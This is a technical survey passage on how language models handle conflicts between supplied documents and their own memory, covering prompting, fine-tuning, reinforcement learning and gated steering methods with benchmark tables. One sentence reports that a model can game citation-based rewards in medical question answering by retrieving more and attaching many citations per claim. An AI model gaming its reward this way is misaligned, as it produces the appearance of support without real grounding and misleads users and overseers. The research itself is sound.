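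Hinting that the model should report both views does not seem to be enough, at least with smaller models. In another test, Sun and colleagues told models to combine the passage with their own knowledge and warned that the source might be unreliable. The correct response was to select both answers. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did this in at most 2.1% of plausible conflicts. The prompt did not explicitly request both answers, and a direct request might work better.

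### What only a prompt can do

Prompting works on any model that accepts text, including closed models whose activations and logits users can't access. A handwritten instruction needs no tuning set, but because models differ, it is worth testing on some planted conflicts, and again when the provider changes the model. An instruction can also express conditions that a single steering direction cannot, such as following a contract on payment terms but adding a note if a date looks impossible.

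An auditor can read a prompt to see what the operator asked for, but can't do the same with a steering vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers. However, the prompt doesn't show whether the model complied, and the model's written reasoning is a poor guide to why it chose one source over the other. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. Once phrases such as "the document says" were removed, the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar as in pairs with the same answer. The similarity scores were 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.14 for unrelated questions.

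In one pair, the false document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki was an astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

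## Fine-tuning models to follow retrieved documents

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It can change the weights so that the model follows supplied documents by default, without needing an instruction in every prompt. Chat models have already gone through one kind of fine-tuning, called instruction tuning, in which developers train them on requests paired with good responses. Instruction tuning makes models more faithful to supplied documents at first, as one would expect since many of the requests include a text to work from, but much of the gain can disappear as training continues.

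### Why instruction tuning can reduce reliance on documents

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on three public instruction collections and tested them repeatedly during training. When they trained Llama 2 on the TULU collection, the share of its answers that followed the document on questions about invented world events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. On Memo Trap, the share of correct endings rose from 40% to 70% before falling, and it peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension improved throughout, so a developer who watched only those would miss the decline. Telling the model to prioritise the context did not prevent the decline.

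To find the cause of the decline, the researchers removed different sets of items from Alpaca, another of the collections. Removing the 5% that mentioned countries or capitals did not stop the decline on questions about capitals, so newly memorised facts were not the main cause. Keeping only the 30% of items that came with a text did not help either. The decline almost vanished when they removed the quarter of items whose answers the model could most easily predict without the text.

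In one of their examples, the text says that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument Emmy played, so the model has to read the text. Another example makes the text and question about Einstein instead. Both seem to teach reading, but the Einstein example also rewards recall because the model may already know the answer.

The order of events follows from how training works. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the item pushes up that answer's logit with a force of

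1 − p

Suppose p starts at 0.1 for items like Emmy's and 0.6 for items like Einstein's. The forces are 0.9 and 0.4, so the Emmy items dominate and training increases attention to the text. Later, p might be 0.95 and 0.8, which gives forces of 0.05 and 0.2. The Einstein items now dominate, and the model can improve on them by attending to "Einstein" and recalling the fact. Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, under simplifying assumptions. They also showed that training can store the Emmy facts in the weights, so that the model can recall them as it does the Einstein facts.

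Adding counterfactual passages should counteract this, since a model that answers them from memory gets them wrong. The researchers added NQ-Swap items to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size. The model followed altered biographies more often, but it did no better on Memo Trap, and its accuracy on the ordinary passages of SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Adding only 1% to TULU made little difference to either. Training only the weights that determine where attention goes helped on the invented events but not on the biographies or Memo Trap.

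The loss may matter less for full documents than for short claims. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from three families. The tuned models were much less likely than the base models to accept a short false claim, but both versions followed a coherent false passage 88% to 100% of the time.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at using a supplied text when the prompt had the standard chat format. In the 2024 version, they report that few items in three instruction datasets depend on a text from the user. They added a special token to those items during training, and including the same token in later prompts made the model use the text more.

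### Training a preference for the document's answer

Context-DPO makes the contest between document and memory explicit. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Bi and colleagues made the pairs from the same data as ConFiQA:

1. Alter one or more facts in a passage, as in the benchmark.
2. Turn the altered chain of facts into sentences using fixed templates. This is the preferred response.
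3. Do the same with the true chain. This is the rejected response.

One ConFiQA item asks for the currency of the country where the film *Gully Boy* originated. The altered passage describes this Indian film as American. The preferred response gives the United States as the country of origin and the dollar as its currency, while the rejected one gives India and the rupee. The replacement program produced the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because it treated "in" as an abbreviation of India. A model trained on such items learns to follow the altered fact even when the rest of the passage contradicts it.

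For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β (r_w − r_l))

r_w = log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)]

r_l = log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here x is the passage and question, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger constant β keeps the model closer to the original, because smaller changes in the probabilities are then enough to lower the loss.

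Before training, r_w and r_l are both 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, r_w − r_l rises to about 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49.

The table gives the percentage of document answers before and after training, under the strict count that excludes negated answers.

| Model | QA (one fact) | MR (one altered fact in a chain) | MC (every fact altered) |
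|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.2) | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 |

Bi and colleagues' headline figure is a 280% improvement for Qwen2. This is an average of relative gains, one of which starts from a score of only 10%. The average absolute gain is 45 points. Training didn't always beat prompting by much. With the opinion and instruction prompt, Llama 2 without this training scored 52.0% on MR and 50.7% on MC, within about 2 points of the trained model.

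The training pairs come from ConFiQA, so results on other data are more informative. On Natural Questions with swapped names, the share of Llama 3's answers that followed the document rose from 60.7% to 98.4%. On MQuAKE, where the prompt states a changed fact and the question requires reasoning from it, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 82.5% with five worked examples.

Bi and colleagues checked general ability only with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. No score fell by more than 2.2 points, and some rose slightly. But TruthfulQA supplies no documents, so it doesn't test whether the model has become worse at handling irrelevant ones. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test ordinary retrieval extensively.

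### Rewarding answers that agree with the document

Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The model writes its own, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called CANOE.

They had GPT-4o write 10,000 training items from Wikidata facts. Half have counterfactual passages. Of the rest, 2,000 state the answer directly, 2,000 require reasoning over several facts and 1,000 combine several passages. For each item, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short one. Its reward is

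R = R_accuracy + R_proxy + R_format

Each part is 0 or 1. R_accuracy is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the expected one, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required sections. To calculate R_proxy, the researchers replace the document with the model's long answer and ask the question again. R_proxy is 1 if the model still gives the right short answer. This avoids needing a separate judge, but a long answer that adds an invented detail to the right fact could still score 1.

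The model writes seven responses to each item, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares them with one another:

advantage of response i = (R_i − average R) / standard deviation of R

If the rewards are 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the three best responses have an advantage of about 1.08, the middle one 0 and the three worst −1.08. Training then raises the probability of the best responses and lowers that of the worst, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

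The reward for long answers was essential. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model copied phrases from the passage regardless of the task. For example, when asked to summarise an article about a comedy club's recovery, it wrote only "Comedy clubs".

They also trained Llama 3 8B with Context-DPO and with plain fine-tuning on CANOE's data. The scores are the percentage of responses that contain the right answer or, for XSum, the percentage of summaries in which an automatic checker found no unsupported statements.

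| Test | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| ConFiQA's questions with true passages | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 84.9 |
| Natural Questions, altered passages | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| FaithEval, false science passages | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| FollowRAG, retrieved passages | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| XSum summaries | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |

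Context-DPO raised the score on ConFiQA by 15 points and lowered it on FaithEval by about the same amount, although both tests reward following a false passage. The most obvious difference is that FaithEval is multiple choice. Context-DPO also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's FaithEval score, from 56.1% to 45.7%. Plain fine-tuning was worse on retrieved passages, where the answer may be missing and memory can help. But it did far better on ConFiQA than in Bi and colleagues' experiments, where training on the preferred responses alone raised Qwen2's score on single-fact questions only from 24.0% to 24.8%. Their conclusion that plain fine-tuning cannot teach faithfulness therefore seems too strong.

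CANOE improved every score, but it had an advantage at test time because the trained model received a system prompt instructing it to reason from the passage before answering, while the other models received ordinary task prompts. ConFiQA is also close to CANOE's training data, since Si and colleagues used the same 41 Wikidata relations and chose subjects in the same way. The gains on FaithEval and the retrieved passages are better evidence that the training transfers.

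Training seems to produce most of the improvement even without false passages. The full training set raised average accuracy on the short-answer tests from 51.9% to 73.1%. When the researchers replaced all the counterfactual items with true ones, accuracy still reached 67.8%.

Newer methods reward the reasoning as well as the answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a small model judges whether each reasoning step is faithful to the context, and its judgments count toward the reward. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) proposes a reward based on contrasting likelihoods. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes how a model can game such rewards in medical question answering by retrieving more and attaching many citations to each claim, so that at least one is likely to support it. The paper's reward therefore takes a retrieval budget into account.

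### Learning from realistic unfaithful answers

In a long answer, a model can state a correct fact and still add claims that the documents don't contain. When asked how Russian Blue cats differ from British Blues, GPT-4o mini correctly took the Russian Blue's double coat from the documents, but then added that the British Blue has a single coat. Swapping one name for another doesn't produce this kind of error. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) produce more realistic errors by disabling part of the model.

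They start from retrieval heads, attention heads that copy information from the prompt. In Llama 2 models, disabling more of these heads made long answers less faithful, while disabling random other heads had no significant effect. The resulting mistakes also resembled the models' natural ones. Their method, RHIO, uses this in three steps:

1. Disable the 100 strongest retrieval heads and have the model answer questions about supplied documents. These are the unfaithful examples.
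2. Restore the heads and fine-tune the model on faithful and unfaithful answers together. One control token marks the faithful answers and another marks the unfaithful ones.
3. At run time, compare the model's predictions under the two tokens.

The loss in the second step is

−log P(faithful answer | faithful token, question, documents) − log P(unfaithful answer | unfaithful token, question, documents)

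This teaches the model to produce either kind of answer on request. The third step applies the context-aware decoding formula, with α set to 0.2, to the model's predictions under the faithful and unfaithful tokens, rather than to its predictions with and without the document.

The researchers tested RHIO on five collections of questions that need long answers, using documents known to contain enough information. For Llama 2 7B, plain fine-tuning on good answers made 73.0% of statements traceable to the documents. Training with the control tokens raised this to 80.0%, and adding the contrast at run time raised it to 82.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's 82.3%. Using context-aware decoding instead of RHIO's contrast worked almost as well, so most of RHIO's benefit comes from the training.

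RHIO's answers may be less complete than those from plain fine-tuning. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the 7B RHIO model covered 42.1% of the expected claims, compared with 47.9% after plain fine-tuning. However, people rated a sample of the 13B models' answers for completeness and gave RHIO 3.8 out of 5 and plain fine-tuning 3.2. These tests measure unsupported statements rather than conflicts with memory, and they always give the model at least one usable document.

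### Directing attention to conflicting statements

The methods above train the model to treat every document alike. ProbeRAG, from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), first looks for the statements that contradict the model's memory:

1. GPT-4o splits the documents into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question.
2. A probe reads the model's activations for each statement and predicts whether it conflicts with what the model knows. Special tokens then mark the conflicting statements.
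3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to attend more to the marked text.

The training loss in the third step is

loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × average of (1 − a)

where a is the attention that a later token pays to a token in a marked statement. Results were best with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Higher values increased attention further but lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model neglected the question and the other statements.

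The researchers trained the probe on pairs of true and edited facts from MQuAKE. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was 97% accurate on MQuAKE, 88% on ConFiQA and 87% on FaithEval. Accurate marking improved the model's F1 score on FaithEval, which was 74.4 with the standard probe, 60.3 with a random one and 61.7 with none.

The next table shows exact-match scores for Llama 3.1 8B, including results for ParamMute, which combines training with suppressed feed-forward layers. The researchers trained every method on part of ConFiQA. The SQuAD passages used here also contain planted conflicts.

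| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, QA | ConFiQA, MR | ConFiQA, MC | SQuAD, with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| Context-DPO | 53.7 | 76.7 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 45.8 |
| ParamMute | 56.2 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| CANOE | 56.3 | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 |
| ProbeRAG without the probe | 47.6 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 44.1 |

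Even without its probe, ProbeRAG beats the other trained models on all three parts of ConFiQA but scores below the original model on FaithEval and SQuAD. So much of its lead on ConFiQA probably comes from fitting that benchmark, while the probe helps the training transfer to other benchmarks. The paper's results for Context-DPO also need caution, because with Qwen3 8B every Context-DPO score is within 0.3 points of the original model's, which suggests that the training run had almost no effect.

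Training the model to attend more to statements that conflict with its memory is also risky, because a planted falsehood is likely to be one of them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a similar problem with measures of disagreement between document and memory. These measures rise when the document is wrong but don't show which source is wrong, so methods that rely on them favor the document most strongly when it is wrong.

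### When documents are missing, irrelevant or wrong

A model can also become too dependent on documents. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions with up to eight relevant documents each. Models trained with more documents per question were more accurate when a test document supported the right answer, but less accurate without a document and more easily misled when the documents supported a wrong answer. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) likewise found that models trained with context attend to it more and rely less on stored knowledge.

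These findings seem to contradict those of Goyal and colleagues, who found that training with texts can weaken a model's reliance on them. The results probably differ because of what the texts add to the model's knowledge. Training can reward recall when a text repeats what the model already knows. But if the text supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to learn, reading them is easier than remembering them, and the model may never store them. Developers therefore can't tell much about the effect from the number of training items that include a document. They would need to check how well the model can answer each item without its document.

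*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) examines whether training can teach a model when to ignore the context. In a simplified setting, fine-tuning taught a transformer to use a counterfactual statement, but the model still did poorly when the statement was irrelevant to the question. If this holds for larger models, a model trained to follow altered passages could answer worse when a retrieved page is about something else.

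Fine-tuning can also weaken other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the older chat model Vicuna 7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but reduced its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter replies explain only part of the drop, since scores also fell considerably among replies of similar length. CANOE shows that training can improve several kinds of task at once. Si and colleagues also found that CANOE's training preserved accuracy on FaithEval's science questions when no passage was supplied. This is a useful check, but accuracy on grade-school science questions is weak evidence about the rest of the model's knowledge.

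### What training costs

Much of the work in fine-tuning is making the training examples. Context-DPO and CANOE generate them automatically from a database, using GPT-4 or GPT-4o to write the text, and *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides a ready-made set of passages with swapped entities. For Llama 3 8B, CANOE's performance levelled off at about 10,000 examples. These methods don't need human labels, but a company that works with contracts or medical records would probably need its own examples, because the gains often shrink or reverse on unfamiliar tests.

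The methods vary more in how much computation they need. DPO needs the probabilities of two fixed responses under two copies of the model. CANOE generates responses during training, seven for each of 10,000 items in each of two passes, or 140,000 in total, and each long answer needs a further run to calculate its proxy reward. Si and colleagues used GPUs with 80 GB of memory and had to move part of the work off them to train a 14B model.

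A model fine-tuned with Context-DPO needs only one ordinary run per answer. CANOE's model also writes out its reasoning, RHIO compares two predictions for every token, and ProbeRAG must split up and check each new set of documents. Splitting the documents with Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4o is cheaper, but it lowered exact match on FaithEval from 64.4% to 59.5%.

All four methods, as tested, require access to the model's weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface, which could be enough to train on preference pairs but not to disable attention heads or add a loss on attention. Fine-tuning is also harder to adjust than a steering vector, whose strength an operator can change for each question. If the training is in a separate add-on module, the operator can switch it off. Otherwise, the operator needs to keep a second copy of the model to go back to the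 original behaviour.

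## Deciding when the document should win

Most of the methods so far push the model in the same direction whatever the question or the search results. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that need opposite treatment. One question is who was originally cast as Indiana Jones. Qwen3 1.7B answered Harrison Ford from memory, but the retrieved passage says that the role first went to Tom Selleck, whose television network would not release him. Pushing the model toward the document corrects this answer.

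The other question is which club based at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for. The model's answer from memory, Manchester United, was correct, but the search had returned a page about a different footballer, Peter Ford, who played for Port Vale and Stoke City. Steering the model toward its memory helps here, while steering it toward the document makes an error more likely.

A document can also be relevant but false. One test passage from Sun and colleagues recommends treating a toothache with sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil. Steering a model toward such a document would make it more likely to pass this advice on to someone with a toothache.

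### When the task settles the question

Sun and colleagues turned the same conflicts into five tasks: copying a sentence from the passage, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory alone, combining the two, and answering from two passages that disagreed. Conflict made little difference to copying but lowered scores on the tasks that needed knowledge.

When told to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 was more than twice as accurate with absurd passages (71.8%) as with the plausible ones that caused the large drop described earlier. The model was much better at ignoring passages that were obviously wrong, but this offers little protection against convincing false documents.

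The researchers also tried strengthening the passage, either by adding an explanation of why it contradicted the model's belief or by repeating the passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation. Both helped when the model was supposed to answer from the passage, and repetition often helped at least as much as the explanation. When the model was supposed to answer from memory, the explanations made it less likely to do so. The effect of repetition on memory tasks is less clear, because the paper's abstract describes it as harmful but the results section says that it did not distract the models too much.

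On tasks that called for both answers, repetition reduced errors overall, but the remaining errors favoured the repeated answer. It therefore seems reasonable to repeat the contract in a contract summariser's prompt, but a system that weighs several web pages should probably remove duplicates.

Memory can also interfere when a model grades answers. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the expected answer to the toothache question, "Yes", and a response that repeated the passage's home remedies. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the remedies were dangerous. On 50 graded examples, its agreement with a human marker was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while agreement between two humans was 0.90. Studies that use a language model as the judge may therefore undercount faithful answers when the documents are false.

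Jeripity Venkata argues that the task matters more than anything else about a conflict. *Three Regimes* distinguishes these situations:

- **The model sees one document.** The document's coherence matters most.
- **The model has already given its own answer.** How well the model knows the fact matters most.
- **The task names the source to use.** This instruction can override the other influences.

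Switching from the document-only instruction to the memory instruction changed the results of the experiments by 29 to 94 points, compared with 1 to 31 points for the other factors. The new experiments did not vary coherence, so the claim about it is based on a comparison of earlier studies.

How well a model knows a fact still matters under an instruction to use memory. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. These are the percentages of answers that followed the false sentence for the least and most viewed groups:

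| Model | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous | Told to use memory: obscure | Told to use memory: famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 53.8 | 55.9 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 39.4 |

The last two columns are based on only 33 or 34 questions per group, but all five models resisted false claims about famous subjects more than false claims about obscure ones.

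An operator who knows the task can settle many conflicts in advance. A model summarising a contract should follow the contract, and a model being tested on general knowledge should ignore any attached page. But an assistant that answers questions from web searches should give the true answer, and the task does not determine which source has it, so the choice has to be made for each question.

### Finding the relevant part of the document first

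One way to decide is to have the model write down what it believes before it answers. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first examined the errors models make when an altered passage contradicts their memory. Sometimes the model gave its memorised answer, and sometimes it abandoned that answer but picked the wrong one from the passage. The table shows how often, in per cent, each error occurred on altered passages from two question sets.

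| Method | MuSiQue: from memory | MuSiQue: misread passage | SQuAD: from memory | SQuAD: misread passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 13.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| Prompting for faithfulness | 9.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Decoding for faithfulness | 7.3 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 16.4 |

Faithful decoding nearly halved the answers from memory, but the combined rate of the two kinds of error rose from 18.8% to 21.6% on MuSiQue and from 23.5% to 25.4% on SQuAD. Prompting did better, with combined rates of 15.4% on MuSiQue and 23.1% on SQuAD. A method can make the model rely less on its memory without making it better at finding the answer in the text.

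FaithfulRAG tries to improve the reading itself:

1. Ask the model what knowledge the question requires, have it write a short passage from that knowledge, and extract individual facts from the passage.
2. Split the retrieved document into chunks and select those closest in meaning to the extracted facts.
3. Have the model answer from the selected chunks and judge whether they are reliable and sufficient.
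4. If they are not, add relevant parts of the full document. Then have the model reason step by step to a final answer.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. For FaithEval and the altered MuSiQue and SQuAD passages, the document's answer counts as correct even when it is false. RealtimeQA contains news questions, some with irrelevant passages.

| Method | FaithEval | RealtimeQA | MuSiQue, altered | SQuAD, altered | MuSiQue, ordinary | SQuAD, ordinary |
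|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 84.0 | 95.2 |
| Opinion and instruction prompt | 68.1 | 75.2 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 96.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 66.2 | 61.9 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 81.9 | 91.1 |
| COIECD | 67.7 | 62.8 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 83.3 | 95.1 |
| FaithfulRAG | 79.8 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 96.6 |

Context-aware decoding lowered accuracy on RealtimeQA by 5 points, as expected if it amplified irrelevant passages. The evidence is mixed, though, because it also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on RealtimeQA but raised Mistral 7B's. FaithfulRAG scored higher than the plain prompt in every comparison, but it needs several model calls per question.

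Most of the benefit seems to come from the final steps. Replacing them with a prompt that put the selected chunks before the full document lowered average accuracy on the first four tests by 22 points, while leaving out the request for the required knowledge lowered it by only 1.1 points. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the plain prompt.

FaithfulRAG compares the document with the model's own beliefs but does little to establish whether the document is true. It uses the extracted facts to search the document, and it draws the final answer from the document's text. This helps with long or partly irrelevant pages, but a well-written false page could pass every step.

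### A gate on every feed-forward layer

SPARK makes the decision inside the network. Several of its developers had worked on ParamMute, which weakens the same feed-forward layers on every question. SPARK instead gives each feed-forward layer a gate, which can weaken or strengthen the layer's contribution at each token. The gate's input is the residual stream h just before the feed-forward part, and its output is a single number:

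α = 2 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

h_next = h + α × feed-forward(h)

Each layer has its own w and b, and training adjusts only these. The value of α lies between 0 and 2. Before training, w and b are zero, so α is 1 and the model behaves as usual. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gates have 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 trainable parameters, or 0.0016% of the model.

The training data include examples of both following a document and resisting it. Li and colleagues used the repeated sampling method from ParamMute to find questions on which the model gave a stable answer without a document. They supplied a passage containing the right answer when the model's answer was wrong, and a retrieved passage on a similar subject that did not contain the answer when the model was right. For Qwen3 8B, this gave 7,216 training examples in which the model should follow the passage and 7,049 in which it should keep its own answer.

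No label says what the gates should do. The model writes four responses to each question, and reinforcement learning favours those with the highest reward:

reward = format score + answer score

The format score is 1 for a properly formatted response with an answer, 0.5 for one without an answer and 0 otherwise. The answer score is 1 for an exact match with the correct answer. Because the correct answer sometimes comes from memory, this rewards accuracy, although the paper calls it a faithfulness reward.

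These are F1 scores on six question sets with ordinary passages. Fine-tuning here means training the model's own weights on example answers.

| Question set | Qwen3 1.7B: plain | Fine-tuned | SPARK | Qwen3 8B: plain | Fine-tuned | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.4 | 65.8 | 69.3 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| SearchQA | 53.9 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 75.1 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
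| Natural Questions | 55.1 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | 62.5 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 82.3 |
| SQuAD | 68.2 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Average | 56.0 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 75.9 |

SPARK raised the smaller model's average by 11 points but the larger one's by less than 1. Much of the smaller model's gain came from better formatting, since rewarding only the format produced more than half of its improvement on the three question sets in the ablation. Gates that could not adjust to each input did almost no better than the plain model at either size, so this adjustment matters.

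The effect is larger than average when the document is wrong. The next table gives F1 for Qwen3 8B, averaged over the same six sets, with questions grouped by which source was right.

| Memory | Document | Plain model | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

SPARK made the model much better at keeping a correct memory and no worse at accepting a correct document, which no fixed push could be expected to do. Average accuracy on MMLU changed by only 0.1 points.

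The middle row contains only questions that the model had already answered correctly from memory, so deleting the document would have produced a score close to 100. SPARK still falls far short of that score, having closed only about a fifth of the gap. Deleting the document is a much simpler method, but it is hard to know when to do it.

"Wrong" also covers documents that are merely unhelpful. The passages come from a search, and none of the four that the paper prints for this case appears to contain a false statement. One passage, for a question about who won Mexico's 2000 presidential election, mentions the correct answer, Fox, but doesn't give his full name. The gates may therefore have learned to detect when a passage fails to answer the question, which is useful but different from detecting false statements.

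### Notes that apply to one question and not another

Relevance is especially important for assistants that keep notes from earlier conversations. Suppose a note lists Brian Niccol as the head of Starbucks. The model should use the note when asked who runs Starbucks, but not when asked who runs another company. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, found that five open models sometimes gave the outdated answer despite a correct note, and sometimes applied the note to the wrong subject.

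Their method, TASK, keeps the fact in a text note and adds a relevance test and two steering vectors. An optional edit to the model's weights can help with questions that require several facts. The relevance test works as follows:

1. **Record the subject.** Run the model on several sentences about the note's subject. Average the activations inside one early feed-forward layer at the subject's last token.
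2. **Make a detector.** Reduce the parts of this average that are common in ordinary text, and scale the result so that the average itself scores 1.
3. **Set a threshold.** Score sentences about the note's subject and questions that ask the same thing about other subjects. Put the threshold halfway between the lowest score in the first group and the highest in the second.
4. **Test the question.** Take the highest score at any token of a new question. If it reaches the threshold, treat the note as relevant.

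For example, if sentences about Starbucks score at least 0.8 and questions about other companies at most 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. The result sets a gate g to 1 for a relevant note and 0 for an irrelevant one. At a middle layer, the method then computes

h′ = h + g v⁺ + (1 − g) v⁻

The adopt vector, v⁺, makes the model use the note, and the restrain vector, v⁻, makes it answer as if the note were absent. The method adds the chosen vector at the last prompt token and at every token of the answer.

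Training v⁺ raises the probability of the note's answer to questions about the note's subject. Training v⁻ uses questions about other subjects, with the note still in the prompt, and brings the model's predictions close to those it makes without the note. A penalty keeps both vectors short. Neither vector stores the fact, since the model gave the note's answer only 1.7% of the time when the note was removed.

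Zhao and Wu tested Qwen3 8B on CounterFact with a note in every prompt, including prompts about subjects the note didn't cover. In the table, "use" is the percentage of reworded questions about the note's subject that the model answered from the note. "Kept" is the percentage of correct answers about other subjects that stayed correct with the note present. "Misuse" is the percentage of questions about other subjects that the model answered with the note's answer. The overall score is the harmonic mean of use, kept and the score on the original wording, so one low score pulls it down sharply.

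| Version | Use | Kept | Misuse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text note alone | 88.2 | 67.8 | 39.2 | 0.811 |
| With an ungated direction toward the note | 88.2 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 0.780 |
| With another note's vectors | 91.5 | 78.3 | 12.8 | 0.875 |
| With the note's own vectors | 96.7 | 81.7 | 7.5 | 0.919 |

The ungated direction did worse than the plain note because it made misuse more common without increasing use on reworded questions. The gated vectors made misuse less common and increased use on reworded questions. A single pair of vectors, averaged over all 300 notes but still controlled by each note's own gate, scored 0.909. Using this pair would avoid most of the 25 seconds of training that each new note otherwise needs.

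The study also compares TASK with ContextFocus, the signed direction from Lou and colleagues, and CAST. CAST adds a vector only when the model's activation resembles a chosen condition, so it also has a gate, but not a separate one for each note. The table shows TASK's lead over each alternative on the overall measure, multiplied by 100. The zsRE set also contains facts with altered answers.

| Model and test | Text note alone | Signed direction | ContextFocus | CAST |
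|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, CounterFact | 10.8 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, zsRE | 5.7 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 43.0 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zsRE | 28.0 | 27.6 | 24.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, CounterFact | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, zsRE | 7.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Phi-4 14B, CounterFact | 20.0 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Phi-4 14B, zsRE | 8.2 | 8.6 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
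| Gemma 3 27B, CounterFact | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, zsRE | −4.6 | −4.6 | −2.6 | −4.3 |

TASK won in every row except the last, but the rival methods mostly scored within 2 points of the text note alone. One reason is that Zhao and Wu tuned the rivals' steering strengths only on Qwen3 8B, which for CounterFact led to a very weak strength of 0.125 for both ContextFocus and the signed direction. Stronger steering would probably have caused more misuse, since every prompt contained a note. The comparison is good evidence against using these directions without a gate, but weak evidence of how well they work when every document is relevant.

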